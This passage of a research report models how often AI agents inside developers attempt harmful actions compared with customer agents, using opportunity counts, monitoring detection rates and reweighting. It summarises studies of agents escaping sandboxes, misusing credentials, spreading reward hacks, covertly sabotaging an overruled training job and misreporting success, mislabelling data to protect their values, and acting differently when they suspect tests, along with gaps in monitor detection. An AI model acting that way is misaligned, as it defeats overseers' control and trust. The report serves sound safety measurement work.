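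OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses time instead. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November. If OpenAI calculated that figure in the same way, it amounts to about 46 hours of running time for each human workday, or fewer than two agents working around the clock. OpenAI notes that its usage figures cover most but not all agent use. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. The two companies' ratios are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers only its research organisation and Anthropic's covers only interactive agents.

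Running time can be a poor measure of opportunities for harm. The Navier–Stokes project took up to 880,000 agent-hours, but if its agents could reach little beyond a proof checker and their own notes, they might have had almost no opportunities for sabotage inside OpenAI. Claude spent two hours repairing the crashing training jobs and may have had several. Counting agent-hours would give the Navier–Stokes project up to 440,000 times the weight of the repair.

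Other measures of output have the same weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure is an even worse measure of opportunities for harm, because a one-line change to an access rule can matter more than a thousand lines of code in a display tool.

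OpenAI comes closer to a breakdown by stratum. It sorted the text that its researchers' coding agents produced into six phases of AI research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a very small share. An analyst could use these categories as the task part of a stratum, but would still need data on access and supervision. Text is also a misleading unit for counting opportunities, because an agent can delete a dataset with a very short command.

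The best estimate of how many runs there are comes from an inference by Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic has reported that one layer of its automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that it flags one to two in every thousand. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

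These totals cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They depend on the accuracy of two rounded figures from separate publications, and the real total is higher if the monitoring skips some of the platform's transcripts. A transcript also may not match an episode, because a platform might split one long run into several transcripts or store several instructions in one.

The 30,000 agents provide a rough check. Running day and night, they would accumulate about 5 million agent-hours a week, or three to six minutes per transcript. The two figures cover different groups of agents, so they can agree only loosely. Still, an average of a few minutes is plausible if a minority of runs are long and a great many are short, including some that other agents started.

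The flags don't count opportunities, because a monitor that looks for harmful behaviour isn't meant to flag an agent that has dangerous access and uses it properly. Nor do 100,000 flags necessarily mean 100,000 attempts. A monitor that wrongly flagged one or two harmless transcripts in every thousand would produce all of these flags without a single real attempt, and people review only about fifty of the flagged transcripts a week. The inference does give a weekly volume of transcripts, which can be multiplied by the share that contain an opportunity. If one transcript in 100,000 contained an opportunity for some harmful action, the platform would present 500 to 1,000 of them a week, and if half did, 25 to 50 million. Anthropic's published figures don't show where in this range the actual number falls.

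### Which figures are missing

Sorting the published figures by what a comparison requires makes the gaps plain.

| What the comparison needs | Internal use | Customer use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of episodes | 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on one Anthropic platform, by inference | Samples of sessions and tool calls, but no total |
| Mix of tasks | Text produced, by phase of research, at OpenAI | Tool calls by industry at Anthropic |
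| Supervision | 3.3 interventions per Claude Code session | A human involved in at most 73 per cent of tool calls |
| Access in each stratum | Missing | Missing |
| Opportunities per episode | Missing | Missing |
| Labeller's error rates | Missing | Direction of the error for human involvement only |

No row has the same measurement for both settings. The supervision row is the easiest to complete because Anthropic already counts interventions per session for its staff and can follow customers' Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It could publish the customer figure in the same unit, broken down by task difficulty and the user's experience.

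Claude Code would also be the best place to start counting opportunities, since staff and customers use the same product. Anthropic could take a short list of harmful actions, such as deleting shared data or putting a flaw into code that others rely on, and apply the same labelling rules to sessions in both settings. It would have to publish the number of sessions in each stratum, the share flagged, and the labeller's error rates for each setting separately. This would compare the two settings for ordinary software work, but opportunities to harm the weights and the monitoring systems would need a separate internal count. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose what their agents may use without human approval, which would help fill the row on access.

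Outsiders have had some access to customer data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies and analysed the results independently, while Anthropic collected the data with its privacy-preserving tool. A group could propose a study of opportunities on the same terms, but it would receive only aggregates, so it would depend on Anthropic for the error rates.

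Internal records are harder to open up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A detailed opportunity count would raise a similar concern because it would reveal how a company divides its research among agents. Attackers might also learn from it which agents hold sensitive permissions. Rates for a few broad strata, without system or project names, would reveal much less and still be enough to replace the invented numbers in the examples above.

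## Estimating how often agents take the opportunities they get

A count of opportunities only becomes an estimate of harmful attempts once the analyst knows the conditional propensity, the probability that an agent takes an opportunity it has. It is tempting to read this number off a developer's monitoring results, but those may divide bad actions by the amount of work instead of by the number of opportunities. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported some unwanted actions, including ones that involved disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A completion is one stretch of output from the model, and an agent usually produces many of them in an episode. Such a rate combines two quantities:

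attempts per completion = opportunities per completion × conditional propensity

Two agents can make attempts at the same rate per completion but differ widely in how often they take the opportunities they get. Suppose each makes one attempt per 10,000 completions. If every completion gave the first agent an opportunity, it took one opportunity in 10,000. If only one completion in 1,000 gave the second agent an opportunity, it took one opportunity in ten. If both agents then moved to internal work where one completion in ten presents an opportunity, and each kept taking the same share of its opportunities, the first would make one attempt per 100,000 completions and the second would make one per 100.

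The denominator also needs checking. It includes only completions that were monitored, and the numerator includes only the actions that the monitoring caught. If each episode has 200 completions, a rate of 0.01 per cent per completion could mean that 2 per cent of episodes contain such an action.

A measured frequency may also come from the wrong population. The system card for Mythos Preview includes monitoring results from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic found the model escalating its access when something blocked it, but found no clear deception unrelated to the task. The company thought these actions resembled some it had seen in deployment, so the kinds of misbehaviour may carry over. But a frequency calculated from these episodes would describe test and training runs, with tasks staff chose for teaching, rather than the work engineers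 give the finished model.

A rate per opportunity that is correct in one setting may not hold in another. Agents used inside a developer may get different instructions than customers' agents, run for longer, have less supervision, work on harder tasks without the usual safeguards, and share their work with other agents. Anthropic calls misbehaviour that appears only in certain circumstances "context-dependent misalignment". Its main worry is that the circumstances that trigger such misbehaviour might also offer good opportunities for serious harm, an overlap it expects to be rare but possible. In that case, an average over all opportunities would understate how often agents misbehave when they could do serious harm.

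### Instructions, safeguards and newer models

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before deployment. The agent gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something outside it would help the agent finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes 26 flawed sandboxes, more than 1,700 scenarios, and bait such as files, credentials or a simulated internet service. The task descriptions may add urgency or ask the agent to search, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox protects real systems.

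Every scenario contains an opportunity, so the results are rates per opportunity, but they depend heavily on which action counts as harmful. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 per cent, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. 杨 counts only use without reasonable authorisation, and gives 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for the newer models. An analyst concerned about agents probing their boundaries would choose the first measure, while one concerned about stolen credentials would choose the second or third.

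The test resembles the sandboxed computer maintenance that both staff and customers might give an agent. It leaves out both human monitoring of the agent and the safeguards in Anthropic's products. It also provides little evidence about access that an agent legitimately holds, such as permission to edit monitoring code, where there is no boundary to cross. Anthropic cautions against treating the results as probabilities of harm in real use.

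Siren is more informative about the effect of instructions. Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and its limits to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before its task), and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission. This cut the rate at which the agent reached outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent. If a developer spelled out these rules for its own agents and customers did not, or the reverse, the same model could behave very differently in the two settings.

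Anthropic also gave the agents a tool for reporting weaknesses and switched on auto mode, which checks commands before they run and is part of many of its products. With all three measures in place, unauthorised use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. For an internal agent that runs without such checks, like the ones that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster, the rate may be closer to that in the original Siren results. If auto mode stops a command that the agent has already issued, the agent has still made the attempt, so the safeguard's benefit belongs in the probability of success. Lowering the propensity as well would count the same safeguard twice.

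The differences between models were as large as those between instructions, so results from the model customers use may not hold for a newer one used by staff, such as Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before because the jump in capabilities was unusually large. The step to Model 2 was smaller, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), which makes Mythos 5 a somewhat better guide to it. But propensity need not change in step with capability, and even neighbouring versions can behave differently. The rate of unauthorised use in Siren halved between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Running the test on Model 2 itself would avoid having to assume that it behaves like Mythos 5.

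### Hard tasks and other agents nearby

The largest experiments on how agents influence each other concern cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and allowed the agent to abort and explain why. Every problem contained a faulty test, so the share of agents that cheated is again a rate per opportunity.

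When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison could mislead, because cheats would tend to appear on problems where agents were most likely to cheat anyway. In later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the file for only some agents. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent.

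The starting rate of 44 per cent in that experiment shows how much the result depends on instructions. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty file and no such sentence in their instructions, 4 of 68 cheated. The phrase "agents that rarely cheat alone" therefore describes how a model behaves under particular instructions.

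The effect also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An analyst therefore could not apply the 94 per cent figure to agents at Anthropic. It would also be unsafe to conclude that Claude models are immune, since Vaid cites another group that found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

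An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The 172 agents that then saw a cheat nearly always saw it marked as rejected, but 59 of them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, 30 per cent cheated after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent if they posted warnings. So a developer that catches bad actions but leaves them in shared files might make them succeed less often without doing much to prevent further attempts.

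The experiments also hint that run length may matter. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Longer internal episodes would give early events more time to affect later choices, but two programming problems are much shorter than a run that lasts all day. Also, in the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

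Task difficulty seems to matter separately. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14 per cent of agents cheated, while none did in small teams with an empty file. In an extreme case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accidentally made a cybersecurity task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. If staff give agents harder work than customers do, their agents will hit more obstacles, and a rate measured on easy customer tasks may be too low for internal use.

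Vaid's teams most resemble groups of coding agents that share a codebase. Both AI companies and their customers have such groups, but they probably matter more inside developers that run thousands of agents together. The agents in the experiments had no dangerous access and no human colleagues. Cheating on a faulty programming test is a much smaller offence than sabotage, although the same conduct in a safety experiment could falsify its result. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the high rates apply only after someone has cheated successfully.

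In a study of 100 research agents at Google DeepMind, some agents cheated without anyone having planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a way to redefine the symbols in a mathematical theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform saved accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The 14 per cent that cheated are a share of all the agents, including any that never saw a cheat, so the figure is not comparable with Vaid's 94 per cent.

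Records of real swarms are harder to interpret. In one case, OpenAI agents exchanged exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* pointed out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Comparing agents that found the board with agents that never did would therefore exaggerate its influence.

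### Agents that object to their task

Agents might also act against a developer because they disagree with what it is doing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in simulated workplaces where one AI model played the people and the surroundings. The study ran each agent scenario 20 times per model and used another model to classify the results.

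The scenario closest to internal use takes place in a fictional alignment project at an AI company. The agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, but the project lead has overruled it, and the training job is due to start that night. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it put a file of zeros where the program would load it instead of the real data. The job finished normally but removed nothing, and the agent reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked about it directly.

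Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did so covertly in 200 runs. But many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. In the Gemini run, the prospect of being noticed led the agent to choose a quieter method rather than deterring it. Supervision could therefore reduce the attempts a developer sees more than it reduces the attempts agents make.

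Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario by trying it on a few of them, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could also still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. More importantly for this report, the rates come from a scenario that combines an objection, a final refusal, disabled safety checks and an easy technical loophole, and ordinary internal work may seldom produce that combination.

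A second simulation inside an AI company tests whether agents leak confidential information when they believe the company is publishing a misleading safety result. Leaks were rare. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 3 of 20 runs, six models leaked in one run each, and six others never leaked. The measure is narrow because it excludes cases in which the agent coached an employee to speak out. In one such run, Claude Opus 4.5 found that it couldn't contact outsiders itself, then gave a hesitant colleague evidence and helped her word a post.

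Another test covers labelling training data, which developers do on a large scale. The models judged whether a Claude model had obeyed its operator in transcripts where it had refused, on ethical grounds, to take part in surveillance or to distress AI systems. Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls when told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away. The figure fell to 16.7 per cent when the prompt reversed this consequence. Stricter labelling rules also lowered it, to 6.7 per cent, but most answers then lacked a valid label, usually because the model refused to give one.

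These transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, so the rates would probably be much lower on routine data. Still, a labelling agent has an opportunity to skew the result with every example it labels, and the test shows that how likely it is to do so can depend on what it has been told about the purpose of the labelling. An analyst who uses a model to label opportunities or attempts could face the same problem.

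In the scenario closest to customer use, an agent helps a founder wind up his company. He asks it to cover up the evidence of a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. These runs are not sabotage because the user requested the harm, and including them in a sabotage rate would make customer use look far worse than it is. In other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The agent decided to do this itself, and Lynch and colleagues count it as a failure despite the ethical motive.

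### When a model suspects a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves roughly as it would in real work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic used a stricter measure, based on the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

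Suspecting a test could plausibly make a model behave better or worse. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in an older scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent, so the awareness had made the model look better than it was. But a model may behave worse if it thinks that nobody real will suffer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated. In the Gemini sabotage runs, the suspicion made little visible difference. The model committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced the suspicion and in 4 of the other 8.

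The size of the bias may differ between internal and customer use, because models can also suspect a test during real work. Internal agents work among evaluation code and documents about alignment, so they might suspect a test more often. In an invented example, a model takes 0.1 per cent of its opportunities when it suspects a test and 2 per cent when it does not.

| | Suspects a test | Opportunities taken |
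|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 96% | 0.18% |
| Internal use | 30% | 1.4% |
| Customer use | 5% | 1.9% |

The test would understate the propensity by a factor of eight for internal use and eleven for customer use. If the two rates were swapped, so that the model behaved worse when it suspected a test, the test would overstate the propensity by a factor of three for internal use and ten for customer use.

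Looking only at the runs in which the model did not suspect a test would not solve this. That would leave 40 of 1,000 tests, and if the true rate of attempts were 2 per cent, there would be a 45 per cent chance that none of the 40 contained one. The model might also have failed to suspect those tests because they were the least tempting.

This uncertainty affects how reassuring the improvement in newer models is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests following an incident at the institute. The competing explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. The effects of better training should carry over at least partly to real work, but an improvement that came from recognising tests might not. Apollo Research (2026)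 argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### Simulated tasks, replayed tasks and observed use

Analysts can try to make simulations more realistic. UK AISI, for example, built a tool that imitates the environment in which a model would normally be deployed. Simulations let analysts create as many opportunities as they need, including ones too dangerous to offer in reality, and change one condition at a time. Changing one condition at a time allowed Vaid to separate the effect of a cheat from the effect of its label.

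Simulated opportunities are less suited to measuring very low propensities. If an agent took none of 1,700 opportunities, this would rule out a propensity above about 0.18 per cent. Ruling out a propensity above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 opportunities, and it is hard to keep that many scenarios believable.

As a compromise, an analyst can replay a real task by stopping its record just before an opportunity and letting a model continue from there with simulated tools. The instructions, code and earlier steps are real, which should make it harder for the model to recognise the replay as a test. The analyst can also run an unreleased model on old customer tasks and a released model on internal ones, to separate the effect of the model from that of the setting. However, the simulated tools must respond sensibly to actions that the original agent never took, the earlier steps may come from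 a different model, and a developer may not be allowed to use its customers' records this way.

Where the replay begins also affects what the result means. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in the models it tested, but when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3 per cent. Treating the 7 per cent as Mythos Preview's general propensity for sabotage would greatly overstate the risk if agents seldom begin such sabotage.

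Observing real use covers the actual tasks, people and safeguards, and supplies enough episodes to reveal rare behaviour. But the analyst sees only part of what happens. Coverage is the share of episodes that any monitoring examines, and the detection rate is the share of harmful attempts in those episodes that the monitoring catches. Both can differ between internal and customer use, so a difference in recorded attempts may come from the monitoring rather than the agents. Observation also can't show how agents would behave with kinds of access that nobody has yet given them.

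Observed use is the better source for estimating how often agents take opportunities for harm, if it contains enough of those opportunities. Controlled tests are better for measuring how much a condition changes that rate, if they use the model in question. The effect of an accepted cheat varied widely between models, so a correction factor measured on a model that customers use could be badly wrong for the one that staff use.

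## Carrying customer rates over to internal use

An overall customer rate can be misleading for a developer whose own agents do a different mix of work. The standard statistical remedy is to calculate a separate customer rate for each type of work, then average those rates, weighting each by that type's share of the developer's internal episodes.

### The transfer formula

The formula for expected attempts applies within each stratum. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every episode presents exactly one opportunity to take an action from a fixed list of harmful ones. The propensity in a stratum is then the number of attempts divided by the number of episodes. Adding up the expected attempts in all strata and dividing by the total number of internal episodes gives:

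internal rate = sum over strata of (internal share × propensity in that stratum)

The internal share is the fraction of internal episodes that belong to the stratum. If opportunities per episode vary across strata, the analyst multiplies each term by the number of opportunities per episode in its stratum. To predict the internal rate from customer records, the analyst uses the propensities measured in customer use.

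Suppose a developer has records of 10 million customer episodes. In 99 per cent of them the agent does ordinary work, and in 1 per cent it can reach sensitive credentials, such as the access keys to a payment system. Monitoring finds ten harmful attempts, all in episodes where the agent could reach credentials. The developer also runs a million internal episodes. In 70 per cent of these the agent does ordinary work, in 25 per cent it can reach credentials, and 5 per cent involve the systems that train or monitor models.

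| Stratum | Customer episodes | Customer attempts | Internal episodes | Predicted internal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 9,900,000 | 0 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Credentials in reach | 100,000 | 10 | 250,000 | 25 |
| Training or monitoring systems | 0 | None possible | 50,000 | Unknown |

The raw customer rate is one attempt per million episodes, which predicts one internal attempt. But the propensity in the credentials group is 1 in 10,000, and the developer has 250,000 such episodes, so reweighting predicts 25 attempts from that group alone. Reweighting gives no estimate for the training and monitoring systems, because no customer's agent works on them.

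The prediction of 25 internal attempts is uncertain even if every assumption holds. Ten observed attempts are compatible with an underlying average of about 5 to 18, at 95 per cent confidence, so the internal prediction could be from 12 to 46. The ordinary group would add at most about 0.2 internal attempts, because no attempts were found in 9.9 million episodes.

An analyst can get the same answer by weighting individual episodes. Each ordinary customer episode counts as about 0.71 episodes (0.70 ÷ 0.99), and each credentials episode counts as 25 (0.25 ÷ 0.01). Weighting is more practical when each episode has dozens of features and the analyst has to estimate the weights with a statistical model.

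### What has to be the same in both settings

Under covariate shift, two populations contain different mixes of cases, but each kind of case has the same chance of the outcome in both. Reweighting corrects for the difference in mix but not for a difference in the chance itself, so the formula is valid only if agents in the same stratum have the same propensity in both settings. The model generally has to be the same too, since propensities can differ widely even between neighbouring versions.

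Research on transportability asks a broader question: which differences between two populations affect the outcome, and has the analyst measured them in both? Supervision is an obvious candidate here. Suppose that a person watches the agent in 90,000 of the 100,000 customer episodes with credentials, and that two of the ten attempts occur there. The other eight occur in the 10,000 unwatched episodes. Inside the developer, the proportions are nearly reversed, with 50,000 watched episodes and 200,000 unwatched ones. The prediction becomes:

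50,000 × 2 ÷ 90,000 + 200,000 × 8 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 161 attempts

The earlier figure of 25 was too low by a factor of six because it averaged over a difference that affected the estimate. Dividing the strata further makes equal propensities more plausible but leaves fewer customer episodes in each stratum. The prediction of 160 attempts in unwatched internal episodes is already based on only eight observed attempts. With a few more divisions, some internal strata would have no matching customer episodes.

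This would violate overlap, the condition that every stratum found in internal use also occurs in the customer data. Some differences violate it however the analyst draws the strata. For example, an internal agent may be able to tell from the surrounding code and documents that it is working for the company that trains it, and hardly any customer's agent is in that position. Anthropic suspected that this knowledge affects propensity when it argued that self-preservation would be more salient to a model used internally. If it does, reweighting customer records cannot show by how much.

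The analyst can instead show how much the prediction would change if the propensities differed. If internal agents were three times as likely to take an opportunity, the 25 attempts would become 75. Experiments can suggest a plausible range for this factor. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, agents reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when their instructions described their limits, a factor of 3 to 25. If customers' agents had such instructions, internal agents lacked them, and the effect were the same for misuse of credentials, the prediction would rise to between 78 and 625 attempts.

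The formula also requires known detection rates, because records contain only the attempts that somebody or something caught. The analyst has to divide the observed number by coverage and by the detection rate:

attempts = detected attempts ÷ (coverage × detection rate)

The example so far assumes that monitoring examines every customer episode and catches every attempt. If it examined 40 per cent of the credentials episodes, chosen at random, and caught half of the attempts in them, the ten detected attempts would imply 50 in total. The internal prediction would then rise from 25 to 125.

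### Episodes that customers never enter

The developer needs evidence from outside the customer records to say anything about the 50,000 episodes on training and monitoring systems. It could assume the same propensity as in the credentials group, which would predict five attempts, but nothing in the data supports that assumption. A better option is to examine a random sample of the internal episodes.

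Suppose staff examine 3,000 of them and find no attempts. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no attempts in the sample would be less than 5 per cent. Dividing three by the sample size is a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 50 attempts in the 50,000 episodes, twice as many as in the whole credentials group.

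The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. A common way to get a point estimate after finding no attempts is to add half an attempt to the count and one episode to the sample. This gives about 1 in 6,000, or eight attempts in 50,000 episodes. That estimate is above zero only because of the added half attempt, so reporting the bound is more honest.

Imperfect detection raises the bound. If the developer has only a 50% chance of detecting an attempt when it examines an episode containing one, finding none in 3,000 episodes is only as informative as finding none in 1,500 with perfect detection. The bound doubles to 1 in 500, or 100 attempts.

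A detection rate of 50 per cent may not be pessimistic for unforeseen behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a test of the company's monitor on 21 real internal transcripts that staff had rated at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor gave them at least that rating 97.6 per cent of the time over repeated runs, but the figure fell to 69 per cent on 63 borderline transcripts. To imitate unforeseen misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed the description of each transcript's category from the monitor's instructions. Less than half of the severity 3 cases still received that rating, although 95 per cent got at least a 2. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so more than half of such cases could have missed the usual human review.

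### How much ten million episodes are worth

Reweighting makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests, because a few episodes end up carrying most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give an estimate of the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights are 0.71 for 9.9 million episodes and 25 for the other 100,000. This gives an effective sample size of about 1.3 million, or 13 per cent of the customer data. The calculation leaves out the 50,000 internal episodes without a customer counterpart, so the figure can look adequate while part of the internal work remains unmeasured.

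The formula also assumes that the outcome varies about equally in every stratum. It overstates the precision here because all the attempts occurred in the credentials group, so the precision of the prediction depends on that group's 100,000 episodes. A random sample of 400,000 internal episodes would contain the same number of credentials episodes. The 10 million customer episodes therefore predict harmful attempts about as precisely as 400,000 internal episodes would, which is 4 per cent as many.

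These calculations treat episodes as independent, but agents often share instructions, code or a message board, and in Vaid's experiments one accepted cheat could spread through a team. If all ten customer attempts came from a single company whose agents had copied the same bad plan, the developer would have seen one outbreak rather than ten separate events. If internal attempts also came in outbreaks of ten, the prediction would still be 25 attempts, but its 95 per cent interval would run from below 1 to about 140.

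Dependence between episodes weakens the bound from direct sampling too. If the 3,000 episodes came from 300 teams of ten agents, and the agents in a team always behaved alike, the developer would have only 300 independent observations. The upper bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which corresponds to 500 attempts. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the upper bound would be about 95 attempts.

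Clustering also makes a period without attempts weaker evidence that the underlying rate is low. If attempts are independent and a developer expects 25, there is almost no chance of seeing none. If they come in outbreaks of 100 and the expected number is still 25, there is a 78 per cent chance of seeing none.

Expected harm can be concentrated in even fewer episodes than attempts are. Suppose that 99 of every 100 credentials attempts cost the victim $1,000 and the hundredth costs $900,000, for an average of nearly $10,000. The ten attempts in the customer records would have about a 90 per cent chance of including none of the expensive ones. In that case, the developer would put the average at $1,000 and underestimate the harm about tenfold, even with a perfect estimate of how often attempts occur.

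The episodes on training and monitoring systems could account for more expected harm than all the others combined. The 25 predicted credentials attempts would cost about $250,000 in total. If an attempt on the training systems cost $10 million on average, one attempt per 2 million of these episodes would cause as much expected harm as the entire credentials group. To rule out a rate that high, the developer would have to examine 6 million episodes and find no attempts, but it has only 50,000.

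A very large developer could collect 6 million episodes of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues inferred a volume of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week for one Anthropic platform. If 5 per cent of those were such episodes, collecting 6 million would take one to three weeks. The developer would have to examine every episode and miss almost nothing, and the result would apply only to the model then in use.

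### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid needing such enormous samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem of low probability estimation, which is to estimate how likely a model is to produce an output with a specified property when its inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution. If that probability is well below one over the sample size, ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller.

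One approach divides the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event may be the result of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and a small sample is enough to estimate each one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this idea to the internal activity of small language models, with one to four layers, to estimate how often a model would produce a particular word or word fragment. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

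The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. Their own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. They suggest that overestimates may be preferable in audits of catastrophic risk. However, the setting they tested is very different from agents' work, where an attempt at sabotage can take hundreds of steps and many different forms.

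In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how risk grows with the number of queries in full-sized models. A query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one if the model answers it a thousand times, so they estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small test set. They used the ten highest probabilities to fit a curve for how the highest values rise as the number of queries grows, then extended the curve to much larger numbers of queries.

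For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the ten most dangerous, produced forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

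Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices, including self-exfiltration. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and had it choose between two actions in a described scenario. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. A choice between two written options is much easier to measure than an agent's behaviour over a long task, and Jones and colleagues caution that the model's answers might not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

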